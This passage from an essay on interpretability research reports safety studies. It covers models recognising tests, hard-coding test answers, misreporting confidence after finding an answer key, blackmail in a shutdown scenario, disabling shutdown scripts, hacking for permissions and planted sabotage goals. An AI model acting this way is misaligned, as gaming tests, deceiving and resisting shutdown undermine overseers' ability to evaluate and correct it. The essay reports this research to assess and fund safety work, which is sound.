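Tools that read or changed a model's internals helped less, and only with some targets. They raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent for models trained on documents and given the weaker concealment training, but when models had the stronger concealment training, the agent did slightly worse with these tools than with none. Sparse autoencoders gave little overall benefit on any type of target. Steering models towards honesty cut the success rate to 22.3 per cent, because the steered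 models often confessed to faults they didn't have and the agent wasted time on false leads.

The agent is partly to blame. One target model faked solutions to impossible programming problems by hard-coding the answers to the test cases. The sparse autoencoder revealed features about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which was a good clue, but the agent kept asking generic questions about coding. A more capable investigator might have followed it up. With another target, which had a hidden bias against AI regulation, features raised the agent's successes from 1 to 8 of 16 runs, while two black-box tools each raised them to 15.

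These results also don't show that black-box methods are good enough. The hardest targets had both training on conversations and the stronger concealment training, and on these no tool of either kind improved on plain conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points. Sheshadri and colleagues also cite a separate auditing game in which black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed. Their own targets may be unusually easy to audit, because narrow training of this kind changes only a small, readable part of a model's internals.

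### When Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised the tests

In 2025 Anthropic faced the problem in a model it was about to release. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, a report published with the model on how the company tested it, describes 100 invented scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave. The previous model, Claude Sonnet 4, misbehaved in about 11 per cent of them, and Sonnet 4.5 in none. But Sonnet 4.5 remarked in over 80 per cent of its responses that the situation looked like a test. It might have scored perfectly because it had better values, or only because it was better at noticing tests.

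The researchers tried to separate these explanations by weakening the model's internal representation of being in a test. They built four steering vectors from pairs of short prompts. For example, they recorded the activations after "The following is a fictional scenario." and subtracted those after "The following is a real scenario." The resulting vector should roughly represent fictionality. They took ten more vectors from sparse autoencoder features with labels such as "fake or suspicious content" and "living in a simulation or dream". Then they subtracted one vector at a time from the model's activations while it worked through the scenarios.

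All 14 vectors made the model mention tests less often. Some also brought misbehaviour back, at rates of up to 8 or 9 per cent, though most gave rates between 0 and 5 per cent. In one scenario, the model plays an assistant that has been sharing a company's secret techniques with students and can delete the evidence without leaving a record. Sonnet 4.5 normally refuses, but with one of the test-related vectors subtracted, it finished its routine tasks and deleted the files. As a control, the researchers subtracted ten random features at the same strength and saw no misbehaviour, so merely disturbing the model doesn't explain the effect.

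This is the DeepMind essay's leading example of useful work on internals. A standard safety test had stopped working on a frontier model, and people who knew how to manipulate activations partly repaired it without understanding much about how the model worked. The obvious alternative is to write more convincing tests, but the essay points out that this is hard when a model can recognise text that another model wrote.

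It also made the DeepMind team more doubtful about sparse autoencoders. The team reports that the best vector came from a single pair of prompts. Making such a vector takes two sentences and two runs of the model, whereas researchers must train and interpret a sparse autoencoder before they can use one of its features. They had accepted this extra work partly because they hoped to find cleaner directions for abstract concepts, and the DeepMind team says that a year earlier it would have predicted that sparse autoencoders would make this task easier. If a vector made from two sentences works at least as well, researchers need another reason to do the extra work.

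Before the steering experiment, Anthropic had compared versions of Sonnet 4.5 from different stages of training to see which features had become more active on tests of misalignment. Several of these features concerned fake or fictional content. A pair of prompts can only isolate a concept that someone has already thought of, whereas this comparison suggested what to look for. Features also did well in longer, more varied audits, where the feature for fake or suspicious content was among the vectors that increased several kinds of bad behaviour. The Sonnet 4.5 results are therefore evidence against using feature dictionaries to control a known concept, but much weaker evidence against using them to find an unknown one.

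The 8 per cent figure comes from the most effective of many vectors, at strengths the researchers adjusted by hand, so it doesn't measure the model's true rate of misbehaviour. On a 50-prompt test of research sabotage, the same approach raised misbehaviour from zero to a few per cent, while Sonnet 4's rate was over 40 per cent. On a test about financial crime, misbehaviour stayed at zero. Anthropic concluded that Sonnet 4.5 behaved well partly because it recognised tests and partly because it had really improved. The company couldn't rule out that some vectors also carried information about ethics, or that steering had damaged the model's reasoning a little. It added that the model was not necessarily scheming to pass, since noticing a test might remind it of its principles.

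### Putting activations into words

Two methods from 2026 try to make a language model's internals readable without a dictionary of features. In one, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic trained a copy of a model, the activation verbalizer, to describe an activation in ordinary English. A second copy reconstructs the activation from the description alone, and training reduces the average squared distance between the reconstruction and the original. The idea is that a description must contain much of the information in an activation if another model can rebuild the activation from it.

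Before Claude Opus 4.6 was released, the method helped explain why an early version sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The descriptions showed that the model represented the user as a Russian speaker well before it replied, and in one case before the prompt mentioned vodka. This led the researchers to suspect faulty training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language, and they found such examples when they searched the data.

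Verbalizers also detected signs that models recognised tests. In a test of whether Claude would do something destructive while coding, the verbalizer's descriptions indicated awareness 16 per cent of the time, although the model never said so, according to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026). The figure was 26 per cent on a popular coding benchmark and under 1 per cent in real conversations. Nobody can directly check what a model believes, so the researchers tested whether the measure changed as expected. It rose when they steered the model towards test awareness, fell when they steered it away, and tended to fall when they rewrote prompts to look more realistic. They recommend using the measure to compare conditions, not to estimate how strongly a model believes it is in a test.

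The most direct reply to the doubts about the 2025 auditing game came when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated it without the training data, giving an AI agent the same model with the same hidden goal. The agent found the goal 12 to 15 per cent of the time with a verbalizer and less than 3 per cent of the time without one, even when it had other interpretability tools. Sparse autoencoders didn't reliably help. This is progress on the part of the game where earlier tools had failed, but the agent still missed the goal in at least 85 per cent of attempts. When it could search the early training data, which contained the invented documents, plain search worked well and the verbalizer added nothing.

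A serious weakness of verbalizers is that they make things up. They sometimes mention phrases that don't occur in the text the model was reading. Researchers can catch those errors by checking the text, but they can't check claims about the model's reasoning that way. *How robust are natural language autoencoders?*, an outside critique, stresses that the training objective doesn't require a description to be accurate or even legible. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues make the same point and advise readers to trust themes that recur across neighbouring tokens, and to confirm them by another method. A verbalizer also writes about 500 tokens for every activation it reads, so running it on everything a model does would take too much compute.

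The Jacobian lens, which Anthropic published in July 2026, is simpler. For each word in a model's vocabulary, it finds the pattern of activity that makes the model more likely to output that word later. Researchers can then list the words whose patterns are active at a given moment. The lens is named after the Jacobian, a table of derivatives that shows how a small change in each internal number would affect each output. It averages these tables over many positions in many texts so that the result doesn't depend on one context.

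Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) returns to Sonnet 4.5 in a well-known scenario where a model learns that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. Earlier Claude models sometimes resorted to blackmail, but Sonnet 4.5 never did. The lens showed "fake" and "fictional" before the model wrote anything. When researchers switched off those and similar patterns, the model threatened blackmail in some runs. The experiment used a different method to find the directions and supports the earlier steering result, but Anthropic ran both experiments.

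In another test, colleagues had trained a model to write subtly sabotaged code. When it answered ordinary coding requests, the lens showed "secretly" and "deliberately" at the start of the response, even when the output looked normal. The lens showed no such words for an unmodified model.

Anthropic estimates that the patterns the lens reads account for less than a tenth of a model's internal activity, and that they matter for multi-step reasoning but not for most routine processing. The lens's readings are also noisy. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, traced much of the noise to positions in the text that corrupt the average. Their improved version, released in October, groups similar activations and largely discards the groups that give poor readings. It recovered the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than the original.

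### Use in release assessments

By 2026 Anthropic was using several of these tools together in its system cards. Astral Codex Ten describes the company's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, in which a probe indicated that the model recognised it was being tested 8 to 17 per cent of the time. Suppressing that recognition made the model somewhat more willing to comply with harmful instructions and misuse, but had little effect on deception or power-seeking. Anthropic also made its tests less obvious, which Astral Codex Ten considers the definitive solution.

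Mythos Preview accidentally found the answer key to a task, then reported low confidence in the correct answer. According to a verbalizer, the model chose to do this because high confidence would look suspicious, a reason that its output didn't reveal.

Researchers used sparse autoencoders to study cases in which a model tried to hack the computer it was running on to gain more permissions. They found that features for security risks and unsafe code were active. Blocking those features made the model more aggressive, apparently because it had been using them to recognise that an action was risky and hold back. The labels on the features were reasonable, but someone who relied on them to decide what to block, without testing the effect, would have made the model less safe.

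Anthropic now regularly includes this kind of work in its assessments. Another of its system cards lists an interpretability investigation of deception by omission in its contents. In its June 2026 summary for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reported that the model's internal representations could largely distinguish tests from real use, with only modest effects on behaviour so far.

In several of these cases, the model's outward behaviour first seemed odd, and internal methods then helped to explain it. People noticed the Russian replies by reading them, and the suspicious zero on Sonnet 4.5's test came with open remarks about being tested. Similarly, an automated behavioural audit found that Opus 4.6 sometimes ignored the result of a calculation tool. Researchers had rigged the tool to return 492 for a sum whose answer was 491, and the model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The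 verbalizer's output suggested that the model had already worked out the answer and relied on that, and a separate analysis of its features supported this. Without that evidence, the model's reply could have looked like an attempt to deceive the user.

Most of the evidence from 2026 comes from Anthropic's studies of its own models, and outsiders can't inspect those models to check the results. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that one of their experiments, in which a verbalizer tracked Opus 4.6's response to a stated reward, did not seem to reproduce through the public version of the model. Anthropic has released code for both methods and trained verbalizers for several open models, so other researchers can at least test the techniques.

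### Which doubts the evidence supports

Segerie's complaint is strongest against sparse autoencoders. Simpler methods matched or beat them at detecting harmful requests, and black-box tools beat them at finding hidden behaviours. They are still useful for suggesting hypotheses, but many researchers had hoped for much more. His complaint is weaker against work on model internals in general. Steering showed that Sonnet 4.5's clean test score depended partly on recognising the tests, and verbalizers found a hidden goal several times as often as the other tools in the same trial. The disappointing results from sparse autoencoders therefore don't justify refusing to fund probes or steering.

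These results give little support to ambitious interpretability, because none of the successes required a nearly complete explanation of a model. The verbalizer is a language model that nobody can fully explain, and its output describes what an activation contains without showing how the network computed it. The results fit the argument by Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott that researchers should study broad patterns of activity instead of tracing circuits. They show that people have found useful things to do without reverse engineering, but not that reverse engineering is impossible.

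Christopher Potts's criticism that interpretability wasn't helping with safety looks less accurate than it did in August 2025. His example was GPT-4o's flattery, which was discovered from the model's behaviour. The Russian replies were discovered the same way, but a method that examines the model's internals helped to find their cause.

Interpretability can both reduce false assurance and create it. Without the work on internals, Anthropic might have been too reassured by a score of zero. But the blocked safety features in Mythos Preview and the verbalizers' fabrications show that a plausible explanation can mislead people who act on it too quickly.

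The experiments give little reason to dismiss Neel Nanda's doubt about high reliability. The DeepMind probe scored 0.999, but it was tested on harmful requests from users, on one model, with disguises the researchers had chosen, and not on deception by a model that might be hiding it. The auditing experiments are the closest tests of that, and their success rates are far too low to treat a failed search as proof that a model isn't deceptive.

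Even those experiments use models with deliberately introduced faults, so they can't show how well the tools would work on a capable model that developed a bad goal by itself and learned to hide it from probes and verbalizers. In November 2026 Barez and colleagues still considered it unclear whether current methods were suitable or sufficient for the crucial failures that behavioural methods handle badly. The experiments also provide almost no evidence about Nicholas / Heather Kross's worry that interpretability speeds up dangerous progress, because none of them measured whether the findings made models more capable.

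## Does interpretability take too large a share of safety research?

A donor can accept that probes and steering vectors are useful and still want to spend less on interpretability. Even Charbel-Raphaël Segerie did not ask anyone to stop the research, only to consider other avenues. Barez and colleagues list opportunity cost among the risks of mechanistic interpretability, giving the example of heavy investment in the field delaying behavioural safeguards. They expect this risk to matter in the long term, whereas they regard false confidence as a problem already.

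Whether interpretability takes too large a share depends on the value of the next dollar rather than the average value of the dollars already spent. Suppose a fund has $25 million to divide between interpretability and tools for monitoring AI agents. Both have diminishing returns, because the best projects get money first. If x million dollars for interpretability produces 4√x units of safety, and y million for monitoring produces 3√y, interpretability produces more safety than monitoring for the same spending. Spending everything on interpretability would produce 20 units, and spending everything on monitoring would produce 15. But spending $16 million on interpretability and $9 million on monitoring would produce 16 + 9 = 25. If the fund instead gave $24 million to interpretability and $1 million to monitoring, the last million for interpretability would add only about 0.4 units, while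 a second million for monitoring would add about 1.2.

Suppose the fund becomes sceptical and decides that interpretability is worth only half as much as it thought, or 2√x. The best split then gives interpretability about $7.7 million instead of $16 million, a severe cut but far from zero. This result depends on the square-root curve, which makes the first few dollars very valuable. If a research programme achieves little until it is nearly complete, as may be true of ambitious interpretability, the fund might do better to pay for all of it or none.

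How a funder should divide its money also depends on what others spend. If a company already spends $16 million on interpretability, a fund with $9 million should put all of it into monitoring. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) similarly warn in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* that funders may duplicate work if they ignore what companies are likely to do. A foundation could therefore stop funding interpretability without having any doubts about the field.

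### Why so many people chose it

Critics who think the field is too big have tried to explain its growth. *A Rocket–Interpretability Analogy*, a LessWrong post from October 2024, argues that interpretability increasingly dominates alignment research because its findings are commercially valuable. It compares the field to the space race, which at its peak took 4.4 per cent of the US federal budget. That share surprised the writer until a friend pointed out that landing a rocket at a chosen spot on the Moon takes much the same technology as landing one on a Soviet city. Similarly, the post argues, interpretability researchers believe they are saving the world, while AI companies can use their findings to spot inefficiencies in models and build better products. It advises researchers to ask who will cite their work rather than whether they can imagine a good use for it.

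Commenters on *A Rocket–Interpretability Analogy* doubted both halves of the comparison. One pointed out that launch vehicles took less than half of the Apollo budget, and that NASA tended to adapt military rockets rather than the military adapting NASA's. Another thought Apollo's main purpose was to impress neutral countries. On the AI side, one commenter knew of no major capabilities advance that had depended on interpretability. Another replied that Chris Olah's work had shaped how a huge number of people think about neural networks. That may be true, but companies have little reason to fund work whose benefit is spread so thinly across the industry. A third commenter guessed, partly from personal experience, that the direct commercial case accounts for less than half of the funding for company staff who work on preventing an AI takeover, and doubted that it brought much extra money to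 interpretability in particular.

Prestige may explain AI companies' emphasis on interpretability better than profit does. Delaney and colleagues examined what these companies stand to gain from each kind of safety research. They expected few customers to notice progress in interpretability, but thought impressive work would help attract technical staff. They also observed that Anthropic had produced most of the interpretability papers they found, so one company's values and history may explain the emphasis better than incentives that all companies share. If interpretability were an obviously good investment, Anthropic's competitors would probably have published about as much.

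One commenter on the rocket post was confident that many young researchers choose interpretability because it also qualifies them for ordinary, well-paid machine learning jobs. Another asked whether people might drift towards interpretability because they already like machine learning engineering. A third had talked to many people entering the field and found that they liked its "cleaner" projects, which are easier to understand and less strange to an academic. The post's writer replied that this could easily be the main cause.

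Neel Nanda largely agrees with that explanation. He told Wiblin that the field was probably too popular relative to other alignment research, and called it "an enormous nerd snipe", meaning a puzzle that clever people can't leave alone. The field also has better tutorials, some of them by Nanda, than newer areas of safety, and beginners need less computing power for it than for most machine learning research.

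In *The Field of AI Alignment*, a "postmortem" published in December 2024, the alignment researcher John Wentworth argues that most people in the field work on easy problems because those who attempt the hard ones tend to leave. He compares those who remain to a drunk who looks for his keys under a streetlight because that is where he can see. To show how this happens, he imagines two newcomers, Alice and Bob. Alice tries to work out how to make an AI system reveal what it knows. After a few months she correctly realises that she is getting nowhere, and moves to governance. Bob works on debate between AI systems and produces some small but tangible results, so he stays and his funders keep funding him. It is very hard to measure whether his work affects humanity's survival, but easy to see that he is making progress on something.

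He thinks people also select problems for themselves. A third newcomer, Carol, notices the hardest part of her problem, sees no way to begin and turns back to something easier. She may then tell herself that the easier version is useful progress, or that future AI systems will solve the rest.

Wentworth's argument explains how a field could become too large, but it doesn't show that this one has. He assumes that most researchers are working on the wrong problems, and acknowledges that selection would favour easy work even if easy work were the right choice. His account of Carol is also hard to test, because he treats any reason she gives as a rationalisation. The history of sparse autoencoders supports him, though, because Google DeepMind's team spent months improving a score without knowing whether it was useful, much as Bob might.

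Wentworth's criticism applies to more than interpretability, since Bob, one of his examples, works on debate. Monitoring tools and tests for dangerous capabilities produce visible results just as readily, so on his view a donor who moved money to them would still be funding what is easy to work on rather than the fundamental problems. He would prefer to recruit people with roughly the technical skill of someone with a physics PhD and have them work on those problems in a mostly separate community.

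Dan Hendrycks gave a more personal explanation in December 2025, when he commented on the DeepMind team's announcement that it was changing direction. He thought the community should reflect on its "genius worship", and named Olah, whom he described as a close friend of its inner circle. He wrote that the approach had dominated for years and that its disappointing outcome was entirely foreseeable. He had left interpretability out of his own 2021 list of unsolved problems in machine learning safety. Enough readers disagreed that he added a note asking them to mark what they objected to. One commenter defended the community's attention to exceptional people, arguing that a few individuals have far more impact than the rest.

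Hendrycks helped develop a rival approach, so he is not neutral, but the sudden turn against sparse autoencoders that Christopher Potts described gives Hendrycks's view some support. If researchers defer to a few prominent people, the field can shrink as suddenly as it grew. A junior researcher's prospects would then depend more on those few people's opinions than on the average opinion on a forum.

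### What the same people could do instead

One commenter who doubted the commercial explanation thought interpretability was popular because it offers well-defined projects on which people can make progress and quickly learn whether an idea works. Most research that might help to align a superhuman system offers neither, and the commenter called it "utterly soul grinding". The chance to make progress is also a reason to value interpretability, since another million dollars buys almost nothing when spent on a problem where nobody can make progress, even a vital one. The same commenter often argues that more people should attempt such problems anyway, because otherwise nobody will discover how to make progress on them.

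Researchers are also not interchangeable. In the discussion of Segerie's essay, one participant argued that people rarely do good work on a problem that doesn't excite them, or when they can't tell whether they are making progress. Another asked for examples of purely conceptual alignment research that had succeeded without experiments or proofs. This participant could think of only one, threat modelling, which means working out how AI might cause a catastrophe. The request drew many downvotes but no examples.

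These replies are much more convincing against turning interpretability researchers into theorists than against moving them to other experimental work. Someone who trains sparse autoencoders could use most of the same skills to build monitoring tools or test models for deception.

The two areas in the numerical example may also depend on each other. A commenter on *A Rocket–Interpretability Analogy* noticed that people who propose ways to align AI often say their schemes would work much better with great interpretability tools. If they are right, money spent on interpretability makes other research more valuable. But the tools are of little use unless someone develops the schemes, and the commenter concluded that the field was badly misallocating its resources.

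Nanda questions the assumption that the budget for safety research is fixed. He thinks society invests far too little in AI safety overall, and that some people are much better suited to interpretability than to anything else. If total investment grows, other areas can catch up without anyone leaving interpretability, though this would do little to reassure a researcher whose own funder has a fixed budget.

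### How large is the share?

Delaney and colleagues found 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024, and put each into one category. Mechanistic interpretability had 19 papers, or 24 per cent. The largest category, with 31, was human feedback, which includes training models on people's preferences and proposals such as debate. There were 10 papers on robustness, 9 on safety evaluations, 3 each on power-seeking and honesty, 2 each on removing dangerous knowledge and on designs that are safe from the start, and 1 on deliberately building misaligned models to study. There were none on safety among multiple AI systems or on controlling models that may be misaligned.

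So interpretability had a large share of the papers but didn't dominate. The complaint in the rocket post was about interpretability and "obedience" together, and if human feedback counts as obedience, the two made up 50 of the 80 papers. But human feedback accounted for more of those papers than interpretability did, and it has a more obvious commercial use because it makes chatbots more helpful. The count may also exaggerate interpretability's share, since companies can publish interpretability research with little risk but may keep robustness research secret so that attackers can't learn from it.

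In a much larger count, Silva's *Whose Safety?* (2026) used language models to classify 69,290 papers accepted by ten leading academic conferences between 2020 and 2025. The study is about the neglect of racial harm in AI safety, but it also sorts safety research by topic. Of 2,182 safety papers, 761 (34.9 per cent) were on interpretability, 422 on red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) and 398 on alignment training. Only 28 were on control, scheming and deception, dangerous-capability evaluations or biological risk. A donor worried about catastrophe might consider these subjects the most neglected, but the count omits workshops, preprints and company reports, where some of that work appears.

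Interpretability and closely related work fell from 55.9 per cent of safety papers in 2020 to 32.5 per cent in 2025. The number of such papers still rose, from 19 to roughly 417, but other safety research grew faster, and the total number of safety papers went from 34 to 1,282.

The 34.9 per cent figure depends heavily on how safety research is defined. Silva includes interpretability work if it gives general insight into how models represent things or reason, even in toy models. A linguist's paper on how a network represents grammar could therefore qualify, even if no alignment donor funded it. Most work on making image classifiers robust does not count. Only 27 per cent of the 1,882 papers classed as safety research in an earlier study, which used a broader definition, also count under Silva's. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a literature review that also defines safety broadly, found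 that prominent themes included safe reinforcement learning, adversarial attacks and adapting models to new kinds of data.

Counting papers also means treating a two-week project the same as one that used a company's largest computers, and it doesn't show who paid. Even a perfect measure of spending couldn't settle the dispute. The best split in the numerical example gave interpretability 64 per cent of the money, so a share of a quarter or a third could be too large or too small. To find out, a funder would have to know what the next project in each area would achieve.

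### What experts would do with another $10 million

O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, came closer to asking that question. Between December 2024 and March 2025 they invited 515 researchers to rate areas of technical safety research, and 53 did so. Respondents rated on a scale of 1 to 5 whether solving an area's main problems would greatly reduce the risk of severe harm, and whether an extra $10 million over two years would bring measurable progress. The survey multiplied the two averages to rank the 76 areas that had enough responses. The areas that deal with interpretability or with how models reason ended up far apart:

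| Research area | Rank of 76 | Importance | Tractability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic understanding and limits of language models' reasoning | 12 | 5.00 | 3.50 |
| Validating and applying interpretability methods | 13 | 4.38 | 4.00 |
| Changing pretraining to make models more interpretable | 27 | 4.00 | 3.80 |
| Developmental interpretability (how structure forms during training) | 50 | 3.75 | 3.29 |
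| Interpretability foundations | 55 | 3.38 | 3.43 |
| Feature and circuit analysis | 60 | 3.43 | 3.17 |

Respondents gave most of the top places to forecasting what larger models will be able to do, testing for dangerous capabilities, and overseeing AI agents. This supports critics who would move some money out of interpretability. But respondents also rated applied interpretability highly, and it was among the areas they agreed on most, while feature and circuit analysis, the core of the reverse-engineering programme, was among the most disputed. A donor who followed these ratings would make some of the largest funding changes within interpretability.

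Only three to eight people rated each area in the table, so the scores are weak evidence. The ranking is also only a rough guide to marginal value, because the importance score assumes that researchers solve the whole problem, which $10 million is unlikely to achieve. Still, O'Brien and colleagues asked people to rate areas they knew well, so the lukewarm scores for features and circuits probably don't come from outsiders. In earlier, looser interviews described in *What should AI safety be trying to achieve*, experts were most excited about mechanistic interpretability, black-box evaluations and governance. O'Brien's survey closed the same month the DeepMind team published its disappointing results with sparse autoencoders, so some specialists already had doubts about this part of the field before its best-known teams changed course.

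## What did the leading interpretability teams do when they lost confidence in full reverse-engineering?

Google DeepMind's team was the first to change course. It cut back its work on sparse autoencoders in March 2025, when Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues published their disappointing comparison with plain probes. The team still thought the technique had uses, but Nanda, Smith and colleagues later explained that it didn't seem useful enough to justify the effort the whole field was putting into it. In a talk that December, Nanda called sparse autoencoders "pretty great" for suggesting hypotheses about a system that nobody understands. The team also continued some work on them, and in late December it released Gemma Scope 2, a collection of sparse autoencoders and similar tools for Google's open Gemma 3 models.

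By then the team had made a much larger decision. On 1 December 2025, eight of its members announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that they no longer aimed to fully reverse-engineer neural networks. They would instead work on whatever seemed most important for a good outcome from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work. They anticipate the objection that they are just giving up, reply "Maybe?" and concede that in a strictly technical sense they are.

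Part of their explanation is that reverse-engineering had gone badly. Sparse autoencoders always leave some of a model's activations unexplained, and the team saw no sign that this error would go away. When researchers switch off one component of a model to see what it does, other components partly take over its job, which makes the result misleading. Most existing methods also work poorly on the behaviour that now matters most, which is large models reasoning at length and using tools over many steps.

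The DeepMind team also thought that models had become much more worth studying. Before 2025, researchers had mostly theorised about models that behave differently because they recognise a test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was a real example, and the team took Anthropic's partial remedy as evidence that useful safety work doesn't need complete understanding of a model. That is reasonable for present models, but Sonnet 4.5's outputs openly mentioned that it was being tested. A model that recognised a test without revealing it might have to be understood much more fully.

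They wanted reverse-engineering to continue as one bet among several, but thought the next researcher to join the field would usually do more good on other approaches. They admitted they couldn't easily tell how many people were pursuing the ambitious programme, and that they disagreed among themselves about how much undirected basic science the field should do.

The team's advice also depends on a researcher's goals. The team wants its work to be useful within about ten years, and particularly values work that is useful within two to five, because AGI may arrive that soon. Someone who studies networks for the sake of science can ignore much of the advice, although the team thinks she should still test her ideas on some objective task.

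### How the pragmatic procedure works

Researchers usually start a project from a theory of impact. They pick a "North Star", a goal that would help people prepare for AGI but that nobody can yet test directly. They then choose a proxy task, which they can measure on today's models to track progress towards that goal. In the Sonnet 4.5 case, the North Star is to stop future models from acting differently when someone tests them, and the proxy task is to suppress a current model's recognition of tests.

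Nanda, Smith and colleagues suggest judging a proxy task by asking whether success at it would make you believe you were closer to the North Star. Their own work from early 2024 fails this test, because they see no clear North Star that more accurate sparse autoencoders would bring closer.

The researcher then starts with the simplest methods, such as changing the prompt, reading the model's written reasoning, steering and probing. She develops a new method only if these fail.

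The team followed this rule when it investigated why models sometimes resist being shut down. In the experiment, a model solving mathematics problems on a computer learns that the computer will shut it down when it asks for the next problem. The model sometimes disables the shutdown script, even after being told to allow the shutdown. When the researchers read the written reasoning of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model seemed confused by conflicting instructions to finish the problems and to let itself be shut down, although its behaviour looked like self-preservation. They changed the prompt to make clear that shutdown took priority, and the model complied every time. Palisade, a research group that studies such behaviour, later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models still occasionally resisted with the clearer prompt, so confusion may not explain every case.

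An interpretability team had explained a worrying behaviour without looking at a single activation. Its members say this is no longer mechanistic interpretability, which they define as using a model's internals to understand its behaviour, but they don't much care what anyone calls their team. Their new scope covers any work that uses internals or seeks understanding, not necessarily both. Steering Sonnet 4.5 used internals mainly for control, while the shutdown study sought understanding through prompts and text. Counting only projects that fit the old definition would therefore make the field appear to shrink, even if the same people were still at work.

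The procedure lets researchers explore a promising setting without a proxy task, but only for a fixed period, ideally about two weeks, after which they should look for a task that would confirm what they have found. In one project the team supervised, two trainees compared a model trained to reason with the base model it came from. The two differed mainly at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait", where the reasoning model goes back to reconsider. The base model could also reconsider when given the word "Wait". The trainees guessed that it had the skill but didn't use it at the right times, so they had the reasoning model signal when to go back while the base model did the writing. The combination recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance.

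Jack Lindsey's group at Anthropic worked more loosely. It took an interesting question or a strange behaviour and experimented until it understood what was happening, using objective tasks mainly as a final check. The Sonnet 4.5 result began when someone wondered what would happen if they steered the model towards believing it was in real use. The DeepMind team thought this approach suited a group with excellent judgement and early access to new models, but didn't recommend it to most readers.

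### The defence of ambitious interpretability

Four days after DeepMind's announcement, Leo Gao, of OpenAI's interpretability team, argued in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* that the older programme was still viable. He compares pragmatic methods to finding a bug by printing a few values as a program runs. Each value gives a small clue, but a programmer can build up a false picture from many of them. A debugger shows the program's state directly and may expose assumptions she hadn't noticed. Gao thinks mechanistic understanding would similarly help with questions that outward behaviour can't settle, such as whether a model is scheming.

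He also expects AGI to look very different from current models. Developers who only know that a safety method worked last time may find out too late that it has stopped working. They have a better chance of foreseeing this if they know why the method works. Gao writes that many pragmatic methods will definitely fail at some point and that their users are just hoping they last long enough.

Gao disputes that ambitious work lacks feedback. In 2022 researchers traced how a small language model completes a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Their circuit contained more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, and they didn't try to explain the other main type of layer in the model. Gao and his colleagues instead train new models in which most connections are zero. They can explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about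 six attention channels and neurons in total. Two dozen heads have 1,536 channels, so the new circuits are over 200 times smaller.

To check a circuit, they replace everything outside it with average values and see whether the model can still do the task. They average over all the kinds of text in the model's training data, because averages over only sentences like the one about Mary could carry information about the task and make an incomplete circuit look complete.

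Gao acknowledges that the comparison with 2022 is not quite fair, because his team built its models to be easy to interpret. The method also can't scale to the most advanced models by itself. He hopes researchers can use it to build an interpretable equivalent of GPT-1, OpenAI's small language model of 2018, and that studying that model would teach them how to make an interpretable GPT-2. Even if this works, researchers would still be very far from interpretable versions of the most advanced models.

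These measurements are unlikely to satisfy the DeepMind team. A smaller circuit that passes a stricter test is progress towards understanding a model, but it doesn't show how that understanding could be used. Gao is content to measure understanding because he expects the uses to follow. The DeepMind team regretted making a similar assumption about sparse autoencoders, and now wants to judge reverse-engineering by what it achieves on practical tasks.

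In the comments on Gao's post, a reader questioned whether full understanding is a coherent goal. The reader argued that no person could hold all the detail of a large model in mind, and that answering one question at a time wouldn't help, because being sure of any answer would require ruling out hidden structure everywhere else in the model. If the goal is only to have better evidence than other methods provide, the reader saw little reason to call it ambitious. The reader still liked most of the research projects Gao recommended and wanted them to continue. Another commenter thought people should call a project promising if it might lead somewhere after ten years of effort, perhaps with a great deal of help from AI, even if its present results look very limited.

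Gao said he was giving his own opinion, not necessarily his team's, so his post is weak evidence of how OpenAI would use its staff. But similar work continued elsewhere in 2026. *David Africa's Shortform* (2026) summarises an essay by Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, who had worked on the original circuits research. Cammarata now argues that single neurons mostly don't mix unrelated concepts. When he audited Qwen3-32B, an open Chinese model, about 90 per cent of neurons seemed to have one main function and only 2 to 4 per cent looked like arbitrary mixtures. If he is right, understanding a whole network may be much easier than people assumed, though Africa calls this a working hypothesis and its most optimistic version highly speculative.

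### Objections to planning for impact

Some critics of the DeepMind announcement were concerned more with how scientists choose problems than with circuits. David Bau, who runs an interpretability laboratory at Northeastern University, responded at a workshop that month with a talk he published as *In Defense of Curiosity* (2025). He compared pragmatic interpretability to the very useful spectacles that Venetian glassmakers sold in 1600. Galileo used Venetian glass to build a telescope, and the Senate doubled his salary because he could spot distant ships with it. Galileo then pointed it at the sky, which had no such practical purpose, and found moons around Jupiter.

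Bau supports research on detecting deception but doesn't consider it the field's most important work. He cares more about helping people keep understanding the world as AI improves, for example by teaching them things only AI systems have learned. In this talk, though, he mainly defended a third aim, which is to learn what thinking is now that the human mind is no longer the only example. A reader objected that Galileo had not been idly curious, since he hoped to settle a dispute about the Earth's place in the universe. Bau agreed and revised the text. The corrected example supports curiosity guided by an important question, which is closer to the DeepMind team's position, though it probably doesn't support the team's two-week limit.

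In the comments on DeepMind's announcement, the alignment researcher Richard Ngo doubted that Newton or Darwin could have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially if they had considered only plans that would work within ten years. He feared that constant reasoning about impact steers people away from important science. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind replied that the vast majority of progress comes from marginal improvements, and that these could substantially reduce the risk from AI.

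Their exchange is evidence that the alignment community has not uniformly turned against interpretability. Ngo said mechanistic interpretability was one of only two areas of AI safety that seemed robustly good to him, because its researchers try to discover something fundamental. He was disappointed that its best-known practitioners were moving away from the part he valued. A funder who shared his views might respond by giving more money to reverse-engineering.

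### Do proxy tasks crowd out understanding?

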